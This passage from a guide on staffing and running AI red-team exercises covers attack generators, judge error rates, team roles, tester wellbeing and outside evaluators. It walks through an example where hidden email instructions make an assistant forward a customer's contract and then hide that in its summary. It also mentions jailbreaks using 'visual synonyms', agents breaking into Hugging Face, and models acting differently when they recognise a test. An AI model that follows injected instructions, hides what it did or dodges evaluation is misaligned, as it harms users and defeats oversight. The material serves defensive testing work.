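The researchers also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems for online retail, who wanted to know how recent the generator's attack strategies were and whether its suggestions were becoming repetitive. One described the job as managing "the red teaming agents" rather than doing the red teaming. Four interviews are too few to show how common this view is, but somebody on the team should still be responsible for the generator and the judge, and should record which versions produced each result. Otherwise, a drop in failures might only mean that the generator is out of date.

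### Comparing the three arrangements

| Arrangement | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People first | A new product with unfamiliar failures | The variations stay close to the seeds |
| Automation first | A broad product with known harms | The model fills in the listed categories and may miss everything else |
| Live steering | Inexperienced testers, or attacks that need a decision at every step | Testers may follow the suggestions and accept the tool's verdicts |

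None of these three sources compares the arrangements on the same target. *DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025), a tutorial for researchers, recommends balancing manual and automated methods, but this is practitioners' advice rather than a test result. A company can also change arrangement during an exercise, for example by running AART-style prompts overnight and having people look for injection attacks during the day.

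### Checking the judge

Any arrangement that produces thousands of attempts depends on the judge that decides which ones succeeded, and most of the attempts that even a good judge flags can be false alarms. Suppose an automated generator makes 10,000 attempts against an email assistant and 100 succeed. If the judge catches 95% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures, it flags 95 successes and 495 failures.

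- Real successes flagged: 95% of 100 = 95
- Failures wrongly flagged: 5% of 9,900 = 495
- Total flags: 590, of which 16% are real

The judge classifies 95% of all attempts correctly, but five out of six of its flags are wrong. A team that reported the flags as successes would claim a success rate of 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. At two minutes per flag, a person would need almost 20 hours to check them all.

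The proportion of false alarms depends heavily on how often attacks succeed. The table compares three versions of the assistant, using the same judge and 10,000 attempts.

| Real successes | Flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 68% |
| 100 | 590 | 16% |
| 10 | About 509 | 2% |

As the company repairs the assistant, its judge will therefore seem to get worse, even though nothing about the judge has changed.

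#### Adding a second check

A second judge could examine only the 590 flagged replies. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it will keep about 90 of the 95 real successes and 25 of the 495 false alarms.

In practice, two language models with similar instructions often make the same mistakes. The last row of the table shows the result if the second judge accepts half of the first judge's false alarms.

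| Procedure | Replies for people to read | Real successes among them | Real successes missed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 590 | 95 | 5 | 20 hours |
| Two judges with independent mistakes | 115 | 90 | 10 | 4 hours |
| Two judges that share many mistakes | 338 | 90 | 10 | 11 hours |

The second check should therefore use different evidence from the first if possible. If the first judge reads the assistant's reply, the second could be a program that looks in the mailbox. The extra check also loses about five real successes, which may be too many if each one could expose a customer's private mail.

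People making the final check should read each reply before they see the judge's verdict. The students' agreement with the Detector is a good reason to do this. Mixing in some unflagged replies also helps, because reviewers who know that every reply was flagged already know the judge's verdict.

#### Sampling the unflagged replies

Reading the flagged replies does not reveal the successes that the judge missed. In the example, five of the 9,410 unflagged replies are real successes. A random sample of 200 of these replies would include none of the five about 90% of the time.

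If the team found no successes in a sample of the unflagged replies, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 1.5% of all unflagged replies, or roughly 140, were missed successes. The judge could therefore have caught as few as 95 of 235 successes. To show that it had missed fewer than ten, the team would have to read about 2,400 unflagged replies and find no successes.

A small sample is much better at revealing a large failure than a small one. Suppose the judge can't recognise successful attacks in Korean, so it has missed another 300. A sample of 200 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The team could improve its chances by sampling each language separately and reading extra replies that scored just below the judge's threshold.

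#### Calibrating the judge before the run

The team can also measure how often the judge catches real successes by giving it examples that people have confirmed. Checking the judge against human verdicts is called calibration. If the judge catches 95 of 100 confirmed successes, its true catch rate is probably between 89% and 98%, provided the examples resemble what the generator will produce. The team needs a separate set of confirmed failures to measure false alarms. The team should also test the judge on awkward cases, such as replies that begin with a refusal and then comply.

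With both error rates, the team can rearrange Chouldechova and colleagues' formula to correct the reported success rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (5.9% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 1%, the correct rate. But when successes are rare, a small error in the measured false-alarm rate can change the result greatly. If the team had measured that rate as 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give 2.1%, more than double the true figure. When a target rarely fails, reading the flags is safer than relying on the correction.

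Good methods for calibrating automated work against human expertise are still under development. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) lists identifying and building them among its workshop's goals.

### How instructions shape the search

Whether people or models start the work, somebody has to tell them what to look for. In the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, these instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. People typically received an objective and a list of things they must not do, while models typically received a role, a goal and a required output format, often with an assurance that ethical limits didn't apply.

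In the experiment described earlier, a model rewrote each of the five original sets of instructions to name physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version named only the category, the medium version named loss of life, and the specific version emphasised instructions for making the poison ricin. This gave 45 sets (5 × 3 × 3).

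A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 sets and improved them with PAIR. The researchers sent the attacks to five target models, making 22,500 simulated attacks, of which 20,812 remained after they removed technical failures. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the replies.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate | How it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, medium 16.1%, specific 17.3% | The researchers assigned it |
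| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | The researchers measured it after the rewriting |
| Examples | Present 21.7%, absent 14.4% | It depended on the original instructions |
| Definition of the harm | Present 15.1%, absent 18.7% | It depended on the original instructions |

#### What the researchers controlled

The researchers controlled the type of harm and the level of detail, and they used every original set of instructions in all nine combinations. Differences between the originals therefore can't explain the effect of detail, even without random assignment.

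That effect was small overall and varied by type of harm. Moving from broad to specific instructions reduced the success rate from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm and from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the medium level and then rose to 22.7%.

The specific instructions also covered only one example of each type of harm. Models may refuse to give the recipe for ricin unusually often, so the result for physical harm may not hold for other specific instructions. A lower success rate also doesn't make specific instructions worse, because one usable recipe for ricin would matter more to the model's developer than a dozen successes with something vague.

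#### What they only observed

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because it rests on only five originals. The evidence on length is also weaker, because the long instructions had the highest raw success rate but the short ones did better once the researchers adjusted for the other features.

The results are probably also less certain than the analysis suggests. The analysis accounts for differences between the original documents, the types of harm and the target models, but not for the likely similarity between 100 attacks written from the same instructions. With only 45 sets of instructions, the study provides much less evidence about wording than its 20,812 attacks might suggest.

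#### Why people might respond differently

All the attackers were models, even though the original instructions were written for people. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an explicit definition of harm might make a model refuse, while an example gives it a pattern to copy. Such a definition is unlikely to make a human tester refuse. The main patterns reappeared when a more capable commercial model wrote the attacks, but this doesn't show whether they would hold for people, and the experiment still relied on the same five originals.

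Human testers' instructions should therefore keep their definitions, especially since reviewers need them to judge the results consistently. For an attack generator, the team could reasonably divide the attack budget between broad and specific instructions, and include examples in only some of them. The team should keep the exact wording of the instructions with the results so that readers know what the attackers were looking for.

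### Choosing by task

The best division of work depends on what the company already knows about the product and how easily it can check a result. The recommendations below are judgements based on the evidence above, since no study has tested them together.

| Task | Who should start | How to divide the rest | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product | People, exploring freely | A generator varies their seeds, and people check every flag | A powerful generator with detailed access to the target could start alongside them |
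| Known weakness | A generator, using the attack that already works | A program checks the outcome, and people look for a way around the repair | If attempts are slow or expensive, a tester should choose a few variations by hand |
| Many languages | A generator, using a list of languages and topics that a person has edited | Fluent speakers add local seeds and check flagged and unflagged replies in each language | If the judge misses successes in one language, people should read more of those replies |
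| Expert subject | An expert working with an experienced attacker | A generator produces only as many variations as the expert can check | If a program can check the outcome, such as a dose above a fixed limit, automation can do more |
| Repeated release | A generator, using saved attacks and a fresh search | People examine whatever has changed in the product or the results | If the product gains a new tool or permission, people should explore that part as if it were a new product |

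## What security staff and engineers contribute

Most people in a red-team exercise usually come from inside the company, and people from different professions tend to notice different parts of the same failure.

Suppose a stranger sends a customer an email that contains hidden instructions. When the customer asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, the assistant follows those instructions, finds the customer's latest contract and forwards it to the stranger. It then writes an ordinary summary that doesn't mention the forwarding.

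### Six views of one failure

A security red teamer, who imitates real attackers for a living, would ask what the stranger could do next. The contract names a supplier and a price, so the stranger could send a convincing fake invoice. The stranger might also use the same trick to create a rule that forwards all future mail. Security red teamers know how attackers choose targets and combine weaknesses. They may pay less attention to failures that need no attacker, such as the assistant sending a contract to the wrong Sam. They may also abandon an attack that doesn't work the first time, because ordinary software usually responds the same way to the same input.

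Application security staff look for flaws in a program's code and settings. They would notice that the assistant has permission to send any file to any address, and that the model receives text the customer can't see. They know how to restrict permissions and clean up input, but they may trust a filter too much. Removing hidden text would stop this email, but the stranger could put the same instructions in visible text, worded as an office routine.

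A machine-learning engineer would want to know how often a malicious email gets the model to forward a customer's files. The engineer might send the email 200 times, vary the wording and repeat the test on the next version of the model. Machine-learning engineers can also run an attack generator and tell whether an improvement is real or due to chance. They may be inclined to train the model to ignore such emails, but requiring the customer to approve each forwarded file would be more reliable.

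The product's engineers know why the assistant can forward files without asking. Perhaps customers complained about constant confirmation messages, so the team removed them. A tester would struggle to learn this from the assistant's replies. The engineers also know which logs record the forwarding and can often repair a fault within a day, but they may never have questioned the decision that made the attack possible.

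Safety or policy staff decide which behaviour is unacceptable and how serious it is. They would notice that the contract contains another company's confidential terms, so the failure harms someone who has never used the assistant. They would also ask whether the assistant must tell customers about every message it sends. Without technical help, they may misjudge how easy an attack is and worry more about an elaborate attack than a simple one that anybody could repeat.

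The exercise lead might notice that three testers have recorded the same failure under different names and that nobody has tested calendar invitations. The lead knows the scope, the budget and what everyone is doing, but may not understand the technical details. A lead under pressure may also start counting findings instead of reading them.

| Role | Task it should own | Who can cover what it misses |
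|---|---|---|
| Security red teamer | Planning attacks and combining weaknesses | Safety staff, for failures with no attacker |
| Application security | Testing permissions, connections and ordinary software | Machine-learning engineer, for attacks that get past filters |
| Machine-learning engineer | Running the attack generator and measuring the judge's errors | Application security, for repairs outside the model |
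| Product engineer | Explaining the system, restoring test accounts and repairing faults | Security red teamer, for assumptions the builders share |
| Safety or policy | Defining harm and rating severity | Security red teamer, for how easy an attack is |
| Exercise lead | Setting the scope, assigning work and closing findings | Whoever reproduced the finding, for technical detail |

These are generalisations, and one person may fill several roles.

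### Should AI red teaming grow out of cybersecurity?

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming, the older practice of attacking networks and software. They want the two communities to merge. Their main argument is that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one can't imitate a real attacker. They also point out that components that are secure individually can be unsafe together. In the contract example, the mail server worked correctly when it sent a message for a program that had permission to send one.

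Sinha and colleagues use an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming to show how far apart the two communities are. Every AI team in the review attacked an AI component, but none reported scanning for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. None of the cyber teams attacked an AI component. The division may be smaller in practice than in published papers, however. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's AI Red Team found the outdated copy of FFmpeg by scanning the services that a video application used.

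#### What each community lacks

According to Sinha and colleagues, cyber red teams lack experience with failures that are hard to predict or explain, so they need to learn to run repeated trials and search for rare failures.

Many AI flaws have no complete fix. Researchers have spent more than a decade studying small changes to images that fool image classifiers, but have made little progress in preventing such attacks. Cybersecurity has a few similar problems, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors. The usual response is to block known attacks and add layers of protection that make new ones harder to carry out.

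Sinha and colleagues recommend recording an unfixable weakness as a class and each attack as a separate flaw within it. For the email assistant, the class would be "follows instructions in incoming mail", and the hidden-text email would be one example. Blocking that email would fix only that example, so the class would stay open.

AI red teams, in their view, lack several things that cyber teams have had for years:

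- Threat modelling means describing who might attack, what they want and what resources they have. Without it, a team may spend days extracting information from a model that anyone could find with a web search.
- Rules of engagement set out what testers may attack, what they must avoid and what legal protection they have.
- Disclosure procedures tell other affected companies about a flaw. Researchers once reported a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models. OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.
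- Mature tools make tests easy to repeat. Sinha and colleagues describe most open-source AI red-teaming tools as research code that nobody maintains regularly. This was a little harsh even in 2025, when Microsoft's team was already relying heavily on PyRIT.

Sinha and colleagues also consider the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that cybersecurity habits would hold the field back. Its supporters want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for people who find them. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't distinguish between AI problems and software problems. That answers the objection well for the stolen contract but poorly for the wrong Sam, where there is no attacker to imitate. They advise cyber teams to consult psychologists or sociologists when an exercise covers social harms, but the security team still decides when to ask.

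#### The case for a broader team

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI companies have made red teaming too narrow. It grew out of military war games, and armies later used it to question a plan before acting on it. AI companies mostly use it to look for flaws in systems they have already built.

Majumdar and colleagues propose keeping tests of the model and adding a red team that examines the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the product needs AI and who might suffer if it succeeded. It might also ask why the email assistant needs permission to send mail. If the assistant could only draft replies, the hidden text couldn't have made it forward the contract.

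This approach needs a wider mix of people. Majumdar and colleagues propose that technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for conflicts of values, and subject specialists for effects in the real world. They cite research that found most red teamers employed by companies had limited knowledge of law, ethics, history or linguistics.

Both papers recommend that AI red teams adopt threat modelling and formal disclosure from cybersecurity, and that they test whole systems. But Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that security methods may not transfer well, because AI behaviour varies and depends on its social setting. Both papers argue for a position, and neither tests its preferred kind of team against another.

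The main disagreement is over whether a red team should only imitate attackers or also ask whether the product is a good idea. Security staff should lead the first kind of work but may not be the best people for the second. A short exercise can't cover seven stages of development, but it can use parts of both approaches. Safety staff and the product's owner could first spend an afternoon asking whether the assistant needs each of its permissions, and security staff could then run the attacks. Safety staff should also have the authority to include failures in the exercise that involve no attacker.

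### Should builders test their own product?

The engineers who built a product should test it, but someone else should decide whether it has passed. The engineers can point testers to the forwarding function on the first morning and save them days of guesswork. They can also find and fix simple faults before the exercise begins, so that the red team doesn't spend its time on them.

But builders share the assumptions that shaped the product. If they think of email as something that colleagues and customers send, they may never test a message from a hostile stranger. They also have an interest in releasing the product, which can affect their judgement. An engineer who has worked towards a launch for six months may sincerely believe that the stolen contract is a rare case.

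The FFmpeg case shows why Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves the repairs to product teams. The product's developers installed a secure version of FFmpeg, then moved it into an isolated environment without network access. Isolating it also limits the damage from any future flaw in FFmpeg, but requires knowledge of the application that a red team may not have. Leaving repairs to product teams also means that testers don't give themselves more repair work when they report a serious problem.

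A product team with other priorities may leave a red team's finding in a queue. Sinha and colleagues therefore treat reporting as a joint responsibility. The red team should demonstrate the flaw and argue fairly for its importance, and the owner should work with the red team to repair it. Majumdar and colleagues accept that a company needn't fix every risk, but they want it to track each one and check that repairs don't cause new problems.

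Red teamers and product engineers should cooperate even though their roles are separate. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that "purple teaming", in which attack and defence continue side by side, may work better than a single round of red teaming. Close cooperation can make the red team less independent, however, so the exercise lead should make the final decision on closing a finding. For the stolen contract, a product engineer would write the repair, a red teamer would try to get around it, and the lead would close the finding only if those attempts failed.

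### How Google and Microsoft organise their teams

The two descriptions below come from the companies themselves. Neither includes staff numbers or evidence that the company's red team structure finds more failures than another would.

*How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes a dedicated AI Red Team that works with Google's traditional red team. Some attacks on AI need access to Google's internal systems, so the two teams may work together to get the AI specialists that access. Fabian directs red teaming at Google, and Rosenblatt is an editor at Google Cloud.

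The AI Red Team also uses research from Google DeepMind and information from Mandiant and the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which study real attackers. Google's Trust and Safety team does its own red teaming for abusive content and shares what it learns.

Google's AI Red Team may attack only systems that Google's parent company owns and manages. It never uses real customer data, and instead creates artificial accounts to attack. It keeps a detailed log so that the defenders can tell an exercise from a real attack and check afterwards what they missed.

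Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacking AI to social engineering, which means manipulating people to get information or access. They think an attacker's mindset matters more than a doctorate in computer science. This should encourage companies whose security staff have never tested a model, although Google's team can ask plenty of AI experts for help.

Microsoft's AI Red Team tests for both security flaws and harmful content, according to the January 2025 account by Bullwinkel and colleagues. In 2021 it worked mainly on application security, but a growing share of its operations has since looked for harmful content. It works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define the types of harm. Other teams run standard safety benchmarks, so the red team can focus on particular products and new kinds of harm. The red team is also working with researchers and experts in psychology, sociology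 and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress.

Google and Microsoft differ most clearly in who tests for harmful content. If an email assistant leaked a contract and wrote a cruel reply to a bereaved customer, Google might send the two problems to different teams, while Microsoft's AI Red Team could test for both. Specialised teams can develop more expertise, but someone has to look for failures that no team covers.

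### The effects of disturbing material

Many tests of an email assistant involve material no more disturbing than a fake invoice. But testers who check for threats, sexual abuse or encouragement of self-harm have to read such material, and often have to prompt the model to produce it.

Kim and colleagues measured the short-term effects. Their 20 participants completed questionnaires before and after a 45-minute session in which they tried to get models to produce prejudice against their own group. Distress and negative feelings both rose, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of 1.08 and 1.00. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The participants also became more aware of prejudice against their group, but their own self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions, such as a pounding heart or shame, that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Even so, 14 of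 the 20 said they wanted more time for the task.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of red teaming from that of thinking about discrimination for 45 minutes. It also can't show how long the distress lasted. The researchers excluded seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma, so an exercise without screening might affect people more severely.

Evidence on longer-term effects is thinner. *AURA* (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or generate harmful content, but only nine were red teamers. Those nine worked with such material for a median of 15 hours a week, in sessions with a median length of 1.5 hours. Across all 67, people with more exposure and longer unbroken sessions tended to sleep worse, though nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. Interviews suggested that people could feel worse about themselves the better they were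 at making a model produce harmful output.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) say they think this happens because red teamers actively help create the material. A tester may have to write as a violent racist would, whereas a content moderator only reads such material. They cite a virtual-reality experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. The effect was weaker but still present when the character communicated only by text. The explanation is plausible, but much of their evidence on red teamers themselves comes from the research in *AURA*, so the two papers don't support it independently.

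#### What content moderators' experience suggests

There is more research on content moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for an international contractor. On standard questionnaires, 48.5% had scores suggesting depression and 25.9% had scores suggesting post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

Questionnaires can overstate the number of people with a disorder. The researchers also studied 19 moderators in the United States. Five had questionnaire scores suggesting PTSD, but clinical interviews confirmed a current diagnosis in only one. The interviews also found a current mood disorder in three of the moderators and in none of 26 data labellers and technical-support workers. Nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job, so the study can't show that moderation caused their problems.

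The hours a day that moderators spent on distressing material didn't reliably predict symptoms, while a poorer workplace culture was associated with more depression. But most of the moderators spent about four hours or less a day on it, which left little variation to measure. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, another survey, found more distress among people who saw distressing material every day than among those who saw it less often. Employers should therefore limit exposure, but shouldn't assume that a time limit will make up for bad management.

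#### Protecting testers

There is much less evidence on which protections work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests giving people warnings, breaks and the choice to opt out, monitoring their mood, and letting them choose topics they can tolerate. Kim and colleagues offered most of these, along with a breathing exercise and a discussion afterwards. But participants completed the second questionnaire before the exercise and discussion, so the study can't show whether either helped.

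Testers need to be able to opt out without losing pay or standing. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who stopped, and one participant ended the task ten minutes early. Microsoft also says it needs procedures that let its testers disengage.

Pendse and colleagues recommend varying testers' assignments, based on advice for social workers. A tester might switch from testing with violent images to testing with calendar invitations for a few days. The researchers also draw on the routines actors use to separate themselves from a role. A red teamer could use a separate computer profile for attacks and log out of it at the end of each session.

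One red teamer interviewed for *AURA* found it reassuring to use a prepared list of harmful prompts, because someone else had written it. An attack generator might also reduce the guilt of writing such prompts, though the study didn't test this.

Blurring images, removing colour and turning off sound can make material easier to bear. But 24 of the 67 workers in the *AURA* survey had the option to turn off video and never used it, and one interviewee needed to see images unfiltered to understand their context. A sensible default is to blur everything and let reviewers reveal what they need.

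Pendse and colleagues cite research in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. Having mental-health services available was also associated with less distress, but using them wasn't. People may seek counselling because they are already distressed, so this doesn't show that it fails. Some moderators feared that counsellors would report to their employer, so support should be confidential and independent. It should also cover contractors, who often have no health benefits. Confidentiality agreements can protect details of a flaw while allowing testers to discuss how the work affects them.

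#### People who review automated output

Reviewers need the same protection as attackers. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues thought that reviewing other people's attacks could be riskier than writing them. They gave the job only to a smaller group of workers they knew better, and let them preview a conversation and skip it if they wanted.

Automated testing may make reviewing harder. A judge passes on the replies it flags as harmful, so reviewers see mostly the worst ones. Pendse and colleagues also warn that automated methods may handle familiar material and leave the most extreme material to people.

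The 590 flagged replies in the earlier example would take almost 20 hours to read. Three reviewers, each reading for at most 90 minutes a day, would need five days. The 90-minute limit is only the typical session length among the nine red teamers in the *AURA* survey, and nobody has shown it to be safe.

Reviewers should read each reply before seeing the judge's verdict, but a content warning that appears only on flagged replies reveals that verdict. The team can avoid this by labelling every reply with the attack's topic, such as "threats of violence".

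Rotation may also improve the ratings. One worker interviewed for *AURA* said that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud their judgement. After reading 40 graphic threats, a reviewer may rate the next one as less severe than it is. Qian and colleagues' 2026 workshop treats the conflict between larger-scale testing and testers' wellbeing as an unsolved problem.

### Minimum teams for two kinds of company

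The table gives two examples of possible teams, not tested recommendations. One is for a small company that builds an email assistant on another company's model, and the other is for a large developer that trains its own models and sells several products.

| Role | Small company | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise lead | 1, from outside the product team | 1, full time |
| Security red teamer | 1, who also covers application security | 4 |
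| Application security | Covered by the red teamer | 2 |
| Machine-learning engineer | None; the product engineer sets up an existing tool | 2, one for the generator and one for the judge |
| Product engineer | 1 | 2 |
| Safety or policy | 1, part time, from the legal or customer-support team | 2 |
| Reviewers | The lead and the safety member | 4, in rotation |
| Wellbeing support | An outside counselling service | 1 person independent of the team's managers |

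The small company needs four people, and the large developer needs 18. If the small company has no security staff, its first outside hire should be a security tester, since its own engineers have probably not practised thinking like attackers. It should also run only as many automated attacks as its two part-time reviewers can check.

Small companies often have to combine roles, but the engineer who repairs a fault shouldn't also decide whether the repair works. The lead shouldn't be responsible for meeting the release date either. A large developer could manage with fewer reviewers if most of its tests leave a record that a program can check. It would need more reviewers if it tests images or several languages, or if many of the replies are disturbing.

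## When to bring in outside testers

A company may need outside testers because they know something its staff don't, are better at attacking, or can give a verdict that customers have more reason to trust than the staff's verdict on their own product. Someone who meets one of these needs may not meet the others. A lawyer who has never written a prompt injection might notice that the email assistant's summary gives away a client's negotiating position, while a security contractor who writes injections well could miss the leak. Neither is very independent if they hope for another contract.

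| Source | Main reason to use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Subject specialists | Knowledge of a field, such as medicine or law | They may need help with the attack itself |
| People from affected communities | Knowledge of harms that others overlook | The work can distress them |
| Contracted security firms | Attack skill | They usually want repeat business |
| Academic groups | Attack skill, especially new methods | Their research interests may not match the company's worries |
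| Bug bounties | Attack skill from many people | The rules leave out some kinds of failure |
| Government and non-profit evaluators | Independence, and sometimes rare expertise | The developer usually controls what they can see |

### Matching the tester to the gap

Subject specialists become more important as models improve, because it takes more knowledge to tell whether an advanced answer is dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues describe how scientists helped OpenAI test its o1 models on planning biological experiments and on laboratory safety. The email assistant needs specialists only if its customers do specialised work. If many are law firms, the company could pair a lawyer with an experienced attacker. Members of an affected group bring another kind of expertise, as the South Korean study of prejudice against provincial universities showed.

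A contracted security firm is the obvious choice for a company without its own attackers. At the $200 an hour that professionals earned in Lin and colleagues' study, two testers would cost $16,000 for a 40-hour week. Academic groups may charge less and know newer methods, but they will probably want to publish. The company could also run an open competition.

A bug bounty pays anyone who reports a flaw that meets its rules. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which covers attacker-written text that hijacks an AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that worked on one email in ten wouldn't qualify, although a scammer who sent it to 1,000 customers could expect about 100 successes. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular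 harms, such as biological risks. A lack of bounty reports is therefore poor evidence about anything outside the programme's rules. Bounties work best for a product that is already public, with staff ready to sort the reports.

Government evaluators include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with both, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. A small company is unlikely to get their attention, so a security firm that has no other business with the company is a more realistic choice for testing an email assistant.

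### How OpenAI chooses external testers

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red teaming:

- **Finding new risks.** Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked.
- **Testing safeguards.** Testers of OpenAI's DALL·E image generators got past a ban on sexual images by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.
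- **Adding expertise.** Outsiders may know a field, a language or a region's politics better than OpenAI's staff.
- **Independent assessment.** Outside experts can reduce real or apparent conflicts of interest.

OpenAI first decides which risks to test, and this determines whom it invites. For GPT-4, it prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For DALL·E 3, it was more interested in people who understood misleading images and bias. It also considers testers' education, age, gender, location and languages. The testers may be individuals, academic groups or specialist firms.

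OpenAI then chooses which versions of the model the testers will use and how they will access them. An API lets testers send attacks automatically, while the ordinary product shows them what a customer would experience. A feedback tool can display several replies side by side. Testers usually record each conversation, the type of problem, a risk rating and the reason for it. Their instructions may be open-ended or limited to set topics. For the o1 models, OpenAI asked outside testers to cover resistance to jailbreaks, requests for help planning attacks, uses in natural science, and AI research and development.

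Ahmad and colleagues think internal testing may be more practical when intellectual property or legal concerns make outside access difficult. Their paper describes OpenAI's own practice and doesn't compare what internal and external testers found. OpenAI's external testing process also serves independent assessment less well than the other three purposes. Outsiders can still find new attacks if OpenAI chooses the testers, the questions and the model version, but readers then have less reason to treat the exercise as independent.

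### Who tested what in 2026

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, risks and testing. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said the US and UK government institutes and three private evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, had helped it check for key risks. It said it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

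A list of outside testers can also leave out large differences in the work they did. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, described its early testing for developers as "informal", with no formal commitments about access. METR says that in 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

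Only the three-week exercise was clearly a red-team attack on a company's defences. A review of a risk report mostly checks whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that wasn't public. METR had seen some of it, but didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. Someone who reads that "METR reviewed the model" should ask what kind of review it was, who did it and how long it took.

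The timing of tests has also changed since Ahmad and colleagues described OpenAI's process in 2024. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Testing then was too late to catch the July 2026 incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attacking a finished model also reveals little about risks that depend on the developer's procedures, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

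### The commitments to embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By late November, Anthropic had come much closer than OpenAI to keeping its promise.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

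OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role looks more like a contractor's than an independent assessor's.

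| Evaluator | Staff or time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
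| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A few models, selected tests and many past transcripts | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's arrangements don't yet meet Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, pointing out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It plans to give Transluce broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

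### Terms that decide what a test is worth

Most companies will never host an embedded evaluator, but anyone hiring an outside tester has to settle similar questions. The developers' agreements with these evaluators are useful examples because the evaluators have published many of the conditions.

#### Model version and safeguards

Testing an early model without safeguards can reveal what it can do, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that the results may be out of date by release. Testing a version with all its safeguards shows what an attacker would face. Even then, testers may not see measures such as account bans until customers are already using the product.

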